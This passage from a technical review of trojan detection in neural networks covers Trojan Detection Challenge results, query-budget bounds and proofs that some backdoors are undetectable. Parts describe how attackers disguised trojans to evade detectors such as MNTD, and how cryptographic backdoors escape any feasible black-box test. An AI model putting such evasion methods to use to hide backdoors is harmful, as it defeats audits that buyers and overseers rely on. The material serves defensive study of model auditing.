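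Teams were not allowed to train extra trojaned models, because this would have favoured those with more computing power. The organisers relied on honesty and checked the winners' code. The rule removed the main resource of methods like MNTD, which normally learn from thousands of shadow models. But detectors still had 250 labelled models for each task, about as many as the 128 clean and 128 trojaned models with which Xu and colleagues had reported good results. These examples were also better than usual, because they were full-quality models and the trojaned ones had the same kind of disguised trojan as those in the test set.

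In a separate track, teams built trojaned models meant to evade detection. Each team submitted 200 digit classifiers whose triggers had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers' server ran three detectors, including MNTD, on each submission and ranked teams by the highest AUC that any detector reached. That AUC was 0.941 for ordinary trojans, 0.739 for the organisers' own disguised ones, and between 0.493 and 0.542 for the three best teams. The final round used models made with the runner-up's method.

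| Detector | AUC, detection track | AUC, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| Third-best entry | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS, which looks for neurons that react abnormally | 0.629 | 0.490 |

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the ranking. It rewarded teams for pushing the AUC of the other two detectors, whose rules were fixed in advance, below 0.5. But a defender can turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7 by reversing the detector's scores, so some entries were easier to detect than their ranking implied. The winners still beat the organisers' disguised models after a correction for this.

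MNTD's failure in the evasion track suggests that MNTD-robust may fail too, although the organisers did not test that version. The server trained MNTD after each team had submitted its models, so no team could have known its queries or weights. The server also trained it on labelled examples of the disguised models, using four-fifths of them at a time and testing on the rest, but MNTD still did no better than guessing against the winning entries. Keeping the queries secret is therefore not enough if a disguise works against tuned queries in general.

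The result also weakens Kolouri and colleagues' argument that ULP can be hardened because disguised models still respond differently from clean ones. The disguises in their experiment targeted one particular detector, whereas the winning entries in the challenge fooled a detector trained on those same entries. However, that detector had only a small number of examples, and a defender with thousands might do better.

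The responses did hold some information about the organisers' own disguised trojans. In the target-label track, a modified MNTD named the right label for 28.6% of models, and the winning team did so for 98.6%. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time, given the number of classes in each task.

### What the winning detectors used

Mazeika and colleagues took the near-perfect winning scores as a sign that new detectors may catch trojans that evade existing ones. But the winners had an advantage over a customer with black-box access, because they had the models themselves.

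The team Exness won the detection track. For digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it calculated simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained simple predictors on them. IUB tied for first place in the final round using a deep network that took the weights directly as input. Mazeika and colleagues do not describe the method of Di Tang, the other winner of that round, but they mention that several teams, including Exness, searched for triggers and that most winners combined different methods for different tasks.

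Later work confirmed that the weights contained plenty of evidence of trojans. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treated each model's weights as one long list of numbers. They then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to separate clean models from trojaned ones. At first this worked only on CIFAR-100. A layer's neurons have no fixed order, so weights at the same position in two lists may play different roles. Huster and colleagues solved this problem by sorting the weights by size within each block of parameters.

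| Challenge models | AUC, unsorted weights | AUC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Road signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

These figures come from held-out parts of the labelled training set, because the organisers never released the test set's labels.

The trojans that evaded MNTD's ten tuned queries were therefore still detectable, since even a logistic regression could find traces of them in the weights. This doesn't help a defender who can't see the weights, and it isn't evidence that a better set of ten queries would have worked.

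DeBackdoor provides stronger evidence for black-box detection. Its search for a working trigger reached an AUC of at least 0.9 on models from this challenge. (Popovic and colleagues report that it also beat every competition entry, which is hard to reconcile with the winning AUC of 0.9998, so the two comparisons probably used different models or entries.) Querying could therefore expose many of these disguised trojans if it used millions of queries chosen for each model instead of ten chosen in advance. However, some trojans provably cannot be found with any feasible number of queries.

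The attackers in the challenge had also prepared for a few known detectors but had not seen the winning methods. An attacker who expects weight analysis, or a search like DeBackdoor's, might disguise a model differently. Weight analysis has limits even without such an attacker. In one round of the TrojAI programme, where the training and test models had different triggers, the AUC of Huster and colleagues' method fell to about 0.5. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones, where the marks of a trojan become statistically insignificant.

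### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Berta and colleagues included ULP in a test on larger photographs, where the triggers were whole categories of unrelated images. Of the 50 test models, 25 were clean, 10 had ordinary trojans and 15 had trojans built to evade detection. The detectors could learn from 180 other models, which also included some with evasive trojans. The scores are Youden's J, which is the share of trojaned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1.

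| Method | Youden's J | Models judged correctly, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference models, inverted images | 0.72 | 43 |
| Comparison with reference models, ordinary test images | 0.48 | 37 |
| ULP | 0.28 | 32 |
| K-Arm | 0.00 | 25 |

The disguises are only one possible reason for ULP's low score. Kolouri and colleagues had tested ULP on new triggers, so Berta and colleagues overstate the assumption when they say that ULP needs trojans in training and testing to share the same trigger pattern. But those new triggers were all small patches like the ones in training. ULP also had far fewer training models here than the 800 or more that its developers used.

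MNTD's failures may have other causes. Qiu and colleagues found that it could no longer separate clean models from ones with simple patch trojans once both were fully trained. *TrojanDec* (2025) reports that MNTD was only 50.5% to 55.7% accurate on trojaned encoders (networks that turn images into features for other models to use), even though those trojans weren't designed to evade it.

The inverted images did best in Berta and colleagues' test, perhaps because the defender makes them from the delivered model, so an attacker has no fixed set to prepare for. However, making them requires the model's weights. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the heaviest disguises also made the trojans harder to set off.

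Another recent detector examines models trained on images and text together, and looks for inputs that a trojan has made unusually alike in the model's internal features. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that, in the developers' own tests, the detector still caught 97.5% of the trojaned models when the attacker knew how it worked. As with MNTD-robust, outsiders might find a better attack, and Berta and colleagues say the same about their own method.

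In their method, the mystery shopper's reference models and threshold are also useful only while providers do not know which training task is the test. A provider that recognises the task can deliver a clean model to the mystery shopper and trojaned models to everyone else, without having to disguise the trojans.

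## How does accuracy change with the number of queries?

With tuned queries, detection improves steeply over the first few queries and then levels off. Kolouri and colleagues compared tuned queries with noise images at one, five and ten queries. The table shows the AUC.

| Models under test | 1 noise | 1 tuned | 5 noise | 5 tuned | 10 noise | 10 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, VGG-like | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
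| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Road signs, VGG-like | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Road signs, ResNet-like | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

A single tuned query did no better than a single noise image on digits and on the ResNet-like road-sign models, and it fell well short of ten tuned queries on CIFAR-10 and both sets of road-sign models. Most of the improvement came between one query and five. Going from five to ten changed the AUC by at most 0.02 in either direction. The small drop on Tiny-ImageNet could easily be chance, because an AUC of about 0.93 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 with 100 clean and 100 trojaned test models.

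Several queries can expose different trojans, as in the earlier two-query example, and they also let the detector compare a model's answers with each other. Suppose a clean network that tends to give large logits returns 12 on both of two queries, and a trojaned network that tends to give small ones returns 12 and 5. The detector cannot tell the networks apart from the first answer alone, but it can from the difference between the two answers, which is 0 for the clean network and 7 for the trojaned one.

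The curve has to flatten on digits and CIFAR-10 because an AUC cannot exceed 1. On road signs it flattened at 0.90 and 0.96, so something other than the number of queries was limiting detection, most likely the shadow models. They contained only ten triggers, all different from those in the test, and an eleventh query tuned on the same ten triggers provides no information about any others.

### Why extra queries can hurt

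With noise images, the AUC fell steadily on digits and on the VGG-like road-sign models as the number of queries grew. More queries would never hurt an ideal detector, because it could ignore the extra responses, but learning which responses to ignore is harder with a limited number of training models. Each query adds one number per class to the response vector, while the number of shadow models stays the same. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ten queries give 2,000 numbers per model, at least as many as there were shadow models. A detector that computes a weighted sum of that many numbers can fit almost any labelling of the shadow models, even a random one.

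A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the numbers in the response vector vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and clean and trojaned models differ on only one of them, by d on average. The detector weights each number by the difference it finds between the clean and trojaned shadow models, of which there are N in total, half of each kind. A useless number should get a weight of zero, but by chance it gets a small one, with a variance of 4/N. If there are p useless numbers, the gap between the scores of clean and trojaned models, measured in standard deviations, is about

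d² / √(d² + 4p/N)

Dividing this gap by √2 and looking it up in the normal distribution gives the AUC.

Kolouri and colleagues used 1,000 shadow models for road signs, which have 43 classes. Setting d = 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.61 for one image, which matches the measured value. If the other images add nothing useful, the formula predicts 0.57 for five images and 0.55 for ten. The measured values were 0.59 and 0.54, so overfitting alone could account for the decline. Overfitting does not account for the decline on digits, where there were 900 shadow models and ten classes. The same calculation predicts a drop from 0.94 to 0.93, but the measured AUC fell to 0.86. Luck may have played a part, because a set of ten noise images may not include one as revealing as the single image.

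Tuning the queries mostly avoids this problem because it makes each one somewhat useful. Some of the problem remains because each extra query also adds thousands of pixels to tune.

### Ten queries or several hundred?

Xu and colleagues chose ten queries for MNTD because ten already worked well, and they write that its performance is not sensitive to the number. This agrees with ULP's results, where accuracy stays flat between five and ten queries, but it doesn't show how few queries would be enough.

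Harder questions take more queries. When Oh and colleagues inferred twelve facts about digit classifiers from ordinary images and full probabilities, accuracy rose until about 500 queries, with most of the gain in the first 100. With tuned images, accuracy levelled off at around 1,000 queries. When they tried to identify which of five architecture families a large photograph classifier belonged to, accuracy was 90.4% with 100 ordinary photographs and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

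Accuracy depended little on which ordinary images were used as queries. Across 100 random query sets of each size (1, 10 and 100 images), the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. A defender who cannot tune the queries therefore gains little by drawing a different random set. Tuned images gave higher accuracy than all 100 random sets at every size.

Kahana and colleagues compared 64 queries with 128, using both directly tuned queries and queries from their shared generator. The last two rows of the table show Kendall's τ for ranking photograph classifiers by accuracy.

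| Task | Direct, 64 | Direct, 128 | Generator, 64 | Generator, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a stored digit | 87.3% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Identify a stored garment | 78.4% | 80.8% | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| Rank classifiers, easier collection | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.957 |
| Rank classifiers, harder collection | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.932 |

Doubling the number of queries made almost no difference for the classifiers, but it helped for the networks that store pictures. This may be because a network that stores a picture outputs the brightness of a single point for each query, while a classifier outputs a score for every class. The quality of the queries mattered more than their number, since 64 queries from the generator beat 128 directly tuned ones on all four tasks.

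### What one query returns

When a ten-class model returns probabilities, ten queries give 100 numbers. Ninety of them are free to vary, because the probabilities for each query add up to 1. When the model returns only the top label, each query has ten possible answers and so gives at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which limits ten queries to about 33 bits.

In principle, 33 bits from ten queries is plenty, because the verdict "trojaned" or "clean" is a single bit. In practice, most queries return far less than the maximum, because good models tend to agree on the top label. Suppose 99% of models label a certain image "8" and the other 1% are spread evenly over the remaining digits. The answer carries only about 0.11 bits, so ten such queries give about 1.1 bits at most, and much of that may reflect differences between models that are unrelated to trojans. A trojan that shifts the probabilities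 without changing the top label doesn't affect the answers at all.

When the model under test returns only labels, a query is useful only if clean and trojaned models label it differently. The defender can still search for such queries by tuning in the usual way, because the shadow models return full probabilities.

### Measurements with labels only

MNTD uses probabilities and ULP uses logits, so their main results do not cover classifiers that return only the top label. The closest measurement for fixed queries comes from Oh and colleagues, who found that a single tuned image outperformed 100 ordinary ones on average in this setting.

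| Fact about the digit classifier | Guessing | 100 ordinary images | 1 tuned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of its convolution filters | 50.0% | 49.9% | 88.5% |
| Whether it uses max-pooling | 50.0% | 58.8% | 94.8% |
| Whether it uses dropout | 50.0% | 56.9% | 77.0% |
| Whether it combines several networks | 50.0% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Which part of the data trained it | 14.3% | 30.7% | 29.3% |

For filter size, 100 ordinary images did not help, but one tuned image gave the right answer almost nine times out of ten, even though the network's response to it carries at most 3.3 bits. Tuning did not improve accuracy for the last two facts. Oh and colleagues suggest that a tuned image works best for facts closely linked to the input's spatial structure. This is some reason to hope that tuned images can help detect trojans triggered by a small patch, since these affect how a network responds to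 local patterns. However, a trojan, unlike filter size, is meant to affect few images.

Counting bits query by query can also be misleading, because two queries may give the same information. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies a defender who knows that a model is one of H possibilities and wants to find a working trigger in a list of candidates. For each query, the defender applies a candidate to a fixed image and sees only the label. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of models in which every query, taken alone, is equally informative, because each label is returned by the same number of models. The two families nevertheless require very different numbers of queries in the worst case.

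| Possible models, H | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, if the defender learns only whether the target label appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

In the fast family, different queries divide the possible models in different ways, so each answer can rule out about half of those that remain. In the slow family, an unlucky defender rules out only one model per query. For larger H, the fast family needs log₂(2H/3) queries and the slow family needs H/3 − 1. Hwang and Seok confirmed the budgets in the table with trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

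The last column shows how much the defender gains from labels other than the target. A defender who checks only whether the trigger worked, without distinguishing "cat" from "dog", has to try the candidates one by one.

This is harder than detection because the defender has to produce a working trigger. The proofs allow each query to depend on earlier answers, but in the fast family a list fixed in advance works just as well. It also shows an advantage of tuning queries jointly rather than separately. The loss depends on the whole response vector, so a query that repeats what another has revealed does little to reduce the loss.

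The label-only results for actual trojans come from methods that send many more queries. The adversarial test of Fares and Nandakumar, described earlier, needs at least 100 images. *AEVA* reports that its method caught 91.7% to 96.7% of trojaned models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and passed 95.4% to 99.2% of clean ones. For each label, the method looks for changes that barely push images of other classes over the boundary into that label. In a trojaned model, the change for the target label tends to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger goes, so it has an unusually high peak.

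That search takes many queries because a label does not show which small changes help. The method estimates the direction by trying 200 altered copies of an image, and it uses 40 images per class. On a ten-class model, one estimate for every image from the nine other classes would take 72,000 queries for one suspected label, or 720,000 for all ten. The search may need several such steps.

More images make the method much more reliable. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 47% of images showed no unusual peak for the target label. If images fail independently, the probability that all k fail is 0.47^k, or about 1% for k = 6.

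### A bound on the chance of failure

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, apply similar reasoning to whole query sets. Their defender has n labelled models, sends m randomly drawn queries to each, and classifies a new model by how far its responses are from those of the labelled models. The theory covers any property that divides models into two equally common classes, so "trojaned" and "clean" would be one example.

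It starts by splitting up the difference between two models' responses. For a query q and models f and f′, the squared distance between the responses is

D(q, f, f′) = α₁(q) φ₁(f, f′) + … + αᵣ(q) φᵣ(f, f′)

Each of the r terms corresponds to a direction, which is one way models can differ. The factor φ measures how much these two models differ in that direction, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query brings out the difference. For example, image classifiers might differ in how they respond to bright corners and to blur. A sharp image with one bright corner would then have a positive α for the corner direction and an α of zero for the blur direction.

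Let ρ be the share of queries with an α of zero in a given direction, meaning that they carry no signal there. If directions have different shares, ρ is the largest of them. The theorem states that

probability of doing no better than chance ≤ r × ρ^m + γ(n)

where γ(n) is a term for having too few labelled models, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

One random query misses a direction with probability at most ρ, so m independent queries all miss it with probability at most ρ^m. The chance of missing at least one of r directions is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which gives the first term, r × ρ^m. With five directions, ρ = 0.7 and ten queries, this term is 5 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.14. If the queries miss no direction, any two models that respond differently to some possible query are a positive distance apart. A simple method that uses the nearest labelled models can then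 learn to classify new ones, given enough examples.

Doing better than chance is a weak requirement, because a detector that is wrong 49% of the time meets it. Helm and colleagues also prove a stronger version for cases where the numbers computed from the responses preserve all the information in the responses. The same expression then bounds the probability that the error rate exceeds the best achievable rate by more than a chosen margin, with γ(n) now depending on that margin.

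The bound is useful only if r is small. The theory applies to any set of M possible queries if each query counts as a separate direction, but the defender would then have to cover all M queries, and M is enormous when the queries are images. Helm and colleagues expect r to be small in practice because a particular modification should change a model in only a few relevant ways. Their tests on language models support this, but they did not test trojans. A defender facing many unrelated kinds of trigger might need many directions.

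### From the bound to a query budget

To keep the probability of failure below δ, the defender can allow δ/2 for each of the two terms. Solving r × ρ^m = δ/2 for m and rounding up gives

m* = ⌈ln(δ/2r) / ln ρ⌉

For δ = 0.05, r = 1 and ρ = 0.7, this is ln 0.025 / ln 0.7 = 10.3, which rounds up to 11 queries. The table gives other cases for the same δ.

| Directions, r | Share of queries without signal, ρ | Queries, m* |
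|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 368 |

The number of queries needed grows only logarithmically with the number of directions, r. When the share of useless queries, ρ, is 0.7, doubling r adds about two queries. Increasing ρ has a much stronger effect. When ρ is close to 1, a single direction needs about 3.7/(1 − ρ) queries, which grows without limit as informative queries become rarer. A trigger that random queries almost never hit therefore takes too many queries to be practical.

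The formula assumes that the defender draws queries independently at random, so the theorem does not directly apply to tuned queries. One can still interpret tuning as lowering ρ by replacing queries that usually carry no signal with queries that usually do. Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, would cut the number of queries needed for one direction from 36 to 4. This interpretation would fit ULP's results on CIFAR-10, where five tuned queries detected trojaned models almost perfectly and ten noise images were close to useless. But tuning lowers ρ only for the differences present in the shadow models. For a kind of trojan they lack, tuned queries could carry signal less often than random ones.

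The theory also makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a query is either informative in a given direction or carries no signal there. Helm and colleagues found that most real queries carry at least a little signal, so many weak queries together could provide a usable one. The second is that the detector needs every direction. If each direction corresponded to one kind of trojan, a detector that missed a direction could still catch the other kinds.

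A defender can estimate r and ρ from labelled models before setting a query budget. The defender builds a table with one row per trial query and one column per pair of models, and fills each cell with the squared distance between the two models' responses to that query. A singular value decomposition then breaks the table into basic patterns, and the number of patterns needed to describe the table estimates r. Queries that contribute almost nothing to a pattern are treated as carrying no signal for it, and their share estimates ρ.

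The same estimates can pick good queries from an existing pool, which would help when the defender cannot use gradients to adjust inputs. *Identifying Efficient Queries for Black-Box Model Classification* (2026), which presents the same theory, reports that selecting queries this way made classification more efficient on a real auditing task, even though no one specified which queries were relevant.

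### When labelled models run out

Helm and colleagues checked the bound on artificial problems where they knew r and ρ. Each model had r hidden yes-or-no traits, and its class depended on whether the number of "yes" traits was odd or even. Changing any one trait changes the class, so a classifier needs every direction. Each of 100 queries carried signal in a given direction with probability 1 − ρ, at a random strength. By default, they used 100 labelled models, r = 5 and ρ = 0.7, and they averaged most results over 1,000 repetitions.

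The probability of failure fell exponentially as the number of queries increased, at the rate the bound predicts. It started higher when r was larger and fell more slowly when ρ was larger. With about 20 or more queries, the estimation procedure always found the correct r. Its estimates of ρ were slightly conservative, so the predicted failure rates were never too low.

For each number of labelled models, the failure rate eventually stopped falling as the number of queries grew. With r = 10 and 100 labelled models, it stayed near 0.5 at every query budget tested. Ten yes-or-no traits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the defender had seen fewer than a tenth of them, whereas five traits have only 32. If no labelled model has the same combination of traits as a new model, the defender cannot tell the new model's class even by knowing all its traits, because the most similar labelled models,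 which differ in one trait, belong to the opposite class.

The floor is probably less severe for trojan detection, since models with similar trojans belong to the same class. But it is still a reason to try training more shadow models when extra queries stop helping, as they did for ULP between five and ten. Xu and colleagues improved MNTD's AUC this way while keeping it at ten queries, and Oh and colleagues were still seeing gains at 5,000 training models. A defender who already sends ten good queries may gain more from another thousand shadow models than from another ten queries.

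The theory also suggests why longer response vectors can reduce accuracy. Helm and colleagues give an example in which γ(n) grows in proportion to d/n, where d is now the number of values the classifier reads for each model. Joining all the outputs, as MNTD and ULP do, makes d grow with every query. In their experiments on language models, Helm and colleagues compressed the responses to at most ten values per model, however many queries they sent, and accuracy generally kept rising up to 100 queries. A trojan detector could do the same, but it might discard a weak signal present in only a few outputs.

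## When can no affordable set of queries find a trojan?

More queries or more shadow models help only if at least one query gets a different answer from a trojaned model than from a clean one. The worst case for the defender is a trojaned model that matches a clean model exactly on every input without the trigger. Only a query that happens to contain the trigger can then expose it. If each query does so independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of m queries succeeds is

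1 − (1 − p)^m

When p is small, an even chance takes about 0.69/p queries.

| Chance that one query contains the trigger, p | Chance of success with 10 queries | Queries for an even chance | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 693,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 33.6 million | 0.00003% | 23 million | 101 million |

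The last row is for a trigger of 5 × 5 black and white pixels, the kind Kolouri and colleagues used, when the defender knows where the trigger goes and tries random patterns there. There are 2^25, or 33.6 million, such patterns. At a dollar per thousand queries, a 50% chance of finding the right one would cost about $23,000, which some buyers might pay. If each pixel could be any of 256 shades of grey, there would be 2^200 patterns, and a 50% chance would take about 10^60 queries.

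Tuning does not help against such a trojan if the attacker picks the pattern at random. Each image contains only one pattern in that position, so ten images can cover at most ten of the 33.6 million patterns, however the defender chooses them.

### Why ten queries can still be enough

MNTD and ULP detected many trojans with ten queries, so those trojaned models must have differed from clean ones on more than the exact trigger. Ordinary trojan training makes this likely because it uses images with and without the trigger, and these don't force the network to ignore patterns that merely resemble the trigger.

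An experiment by Hwang and Seok gives a rough idea of how common such patterns are. Their defender searched for patterns of white pixels in an 8 × 8 area that would set off a trojan in a CIFAR-10 classifier. There are 2^64 possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. The search began with 16 random patterns, and in 11% of trials at least one of them worked on at least 90% of images. If all the classifiers were equally easy to set off, each random pattern had about a 0.7% chance of working, far higher than the 1 in 2^64 chance if only one pattern worked. The odds would be worse for a defender who could not narrow the search to one small area and one colour.

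*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a way to find new triggers for trojaned photograph classifiers without knowing the original ones. The new triggers worked about as well as the originals or better. The method did not work on clean classifiers, so the new triggers depended on the trojan. It covered only patch triggers, and it needed the model's weights and a person to pick out suspicious regions.

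Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, extended this to other kinds of trojan. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a patch trojan, the original trigger worked 97.3% of the time and the alternatives 99.8%. For one trained on warped images, the figures were 60.3% and 100%. These alternatives are weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' triggers, because Abad and colleagues calculated a separate change for each image, which can push clean classifiers towards a chosen label too. To check that the alternatives were using the trojan, they steered the search towards the internal features that the original trigger produces. They conclude that detection is easier than people had assumed, since a defender doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

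A detector that reads probabilities may not need a working trigger. Abad and colleagues took 100 images and moved their internal features step by step in the direction the trigger shifts them. The average probability of the target label rose smoothly from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance. A query that only partly activates a trojan can therefore shift the response vector.

Some trojans leave fewer of these side effects. Hwang and Seok ran the same search on two trojan designs meant to resist trigger search, and none of the 16 random patterns worked in any trial. After 32,768 queries, the search had succeeded in about 8% of trials on one design and in none on the other, compared with 87% to 89% for ordinary patch trojans. MNTD also could not distinguish the winning entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge from clean models, which is further evidence that attackers can reduce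 the side effects that tuned queries depend on.

### Testing for behaviour that depends on a hidden context

The rare-trigger calculation also applies to dangerous behaviour that nobody planted. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on a dataset with very little snow and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. In general, the model's output is

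f(x) = g(x, z(x))

where z(x) is a hidden variable, equal to 1 for inputs that set off the unsafe behaviour and 0 for all others. For a trojan, z(x) is 1 when x contains the trigger.

Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one under these assumptions:

- On inputs with z = 0, the two models give exactly the same outputs.
- On inputs with z = 1, their outputs never coincide, so a single such input is enough to tell them apart.
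- Inputs with z = 1 make up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs the model meets in use.
- The tester draws m test inputs independently at random and has no sample of the inputs met in use.

The tester has to estimate the model's risk, which is its average loss in use on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the difference in average loss between inputs with z = 1 and the rest. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error of the estimate for at least one of the two models is at least

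(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the unsafe model is always wrong when z = 1, the safe model is never wrong, and inputs with z = 1 make up one in 1,000 inputs in testing but one in ten in use. The true risks are then 0.1 for the unsafe model and 0 for the safe one. After ten tests, the expected error is at least 0.025 for one of the models. A tester who always answered 0.05 would be wrong by 0.05 for both, so the ten tests can at best halve that error. The bound falls to 0.009 after 1,000 tests and to 0.001 after 3,000, by which time the tester has probably seen the unsafe behaviour.

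### Does it help to adapt to the answers?

The first bound covers only random test inputs, but MNTD and ULP optimise their queries in advance, and a method like DeBackdoor chooses each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava's second bound covers all of these cases. It still assumes that the two models agree on every input with z = 0, but the tester may send any input. The set of trigger inputs is random, and each input belongs to it with probability ε. The chance that m queries include a trigger input is therefore at most mε, however the tester chooses them.

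Adapting each query to earlier answers does not help because every answer before the first hit is the one the safe model would have given. Until then, the tester sends the same queries as when testing the safe model, and could have written them down in advance.

For ε = one in a million, ten queries have at most a one in 100,000 chance of a hit, and an even chance takes at least 500,000 queries. This also limits a detector's AUC. If the trojaned models otherwise come from the same pool as the clean ones, a detector does no better than guessing on the models its queries miss, so

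AUC ≤ 0.5 + mε/2

With ten queries, that is at most 0.500005. Reaching an AUC of 0.9 would take at least 800,000.

Srivastava also states the second result as an error in estimated risk. That bound is only (εL/4) × (1 − mε), or about 0.00000025 for ten queries when L = 1. It is small because the random trigger inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so a tester who reports no risk is almost right. This is reassuring about accidents but not about attacks, because an attacker decides how often the trigger appears.

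Adapting can help a lot when wrong guesses also give information. If the defender had to find the right brightness for a trigger, and each answer showed whether the last guess was too bright or too dark, the defender could find it quickly by halving the range each time. A list fixed in advance would have to include about half of all the possible values. The table compares the number of queries needed in the worst case for this example and for Hwang and Seok's fast and slow families, with 1,572,864 possibilities.

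| What the defender learns from each query | List fixed in advance | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the trigger worked | 1,572,863 | 1,572,863 |
| The label, slow family | 524,287 | 524,287 |
| The label, fast family | 20 | 20 |
| Whether the guess was too high or too low | 786,432 | 20 |

The first three rows come from Hwang and Seok's formulas for adaptive queries. In each case a fixed list does equally well, because the best queries don't depend on earlier answers.

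A small example shows how the two families can need such different numbers of queries when each query alone is equally informative in both. Suppose there are four possible models, A, B, C and D, and each query returns "cat" for two of them and "dog" for the other two, which gives one bit of information. If the first query separates A and B from C and D, a second query that makes the same split adds nothing, but one that separates A and C from B and D gives the defender enough information to identify the model. Hwang and Seok's families also agree on how often each candidate trigger works, so the defender cannot use that measure to determine how many queries are needed either.

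The families still differ in how many queries they need when the defender accepts some failures. In the slow family with 48 possible models, a defender who accepts failing half the time needs at least seven queries, compared with 15 for certain success. This minimum still grows in proportion to the number of models.

To confirm the query budgets for 12, 24 and 48 possible models, Hwang and Seok trained 168 CIFAR-10 classifiers, one for each possible model in each family. The candidate triggers were 4 × 4 patches in one corner. All 6,048 answers to the queries matched the theory. Every classifier was at least 94.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.1% for the clean classifier that Hwang and Seok started from. But they had trained the classifiers to give those answers, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary trojans resemble either family.

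The search for white-pixel patterns was adaptive and tested ordinary trojans, but it isn't clear that adapting helped. The success rate rose from 11% after 16 patterns to between 87% and 89% after about 340. If every random pattern had a 0.7% chance of working, 340 independent ones would have succeeded about 91% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because some classifiers must have been harder than others, but much of the improvement could have come from trying more patterns. DeBackdoor's search has more information to guide it because it reads probabilities.

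### Trojans protected by cryptography

Srivastava's third result concerns an attacker who can set off the unsafe behaviour at will, while the tester almost never does so by chance. It relies on the following assumptions:

- Trapdoor one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist, but nobody has proved it.
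- The attacker has the key, and the model can recognise a trigger made with it.
- The tester sees only inputs and outputs, has a realistic amount of computing time, and cannot compute the function.

Under these assumptions, there are models for which every input in use can be a trigger (δ = 1), yet the tester's chance of telling the unsafe model from the safe one is only negligibly better than one half. If triggers are 128 bits long, each random guess succeeds with probability 2^−128. A tester who had sent a billion queries per second since the universe began would have about a one in a trillion chance of finding one. The last assumption is essential because a tester who could compute the function could use it to make a trigger.

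An older paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), relies on a weaker assumption. It proves that if one-way functions exist, with or without a trapdoor, then for every training procedure an attacker can produce a trojaned classifier that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from a normally trained one. No set of queries that a defender could feasibly send, whether fixed, tuned or adaptive, would therefore detect the trojan.

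Access to the weights does not always help. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, for a restricted class of networks, even a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power can barely tell tampered networks from untampered ones. Their proof concerns a different kind of hidden behaviour, in which the attacker can make very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

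### No guarantee, but some detection

These results mean that even passing ten million queries cannot guarantee that a model has no trojan, and no better detector or larger collection of shadow models will change that. They do not show that the trojans a defender is likely to meet are undetectable, because the proofs are about models constructed to be as hard to test as possible. Srivastava notes that the proofs do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. MNTD's AUC of 0.97 on patches and blended triggers is consistent with all of these results because it measures detection of trojans made by known training methods, which leave side effects that queries can detect.

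Whether queries can find a trojan also depends on how the attacker inserts it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model then has to learn the rule for which inputs are triggers from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule as well as the model did. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

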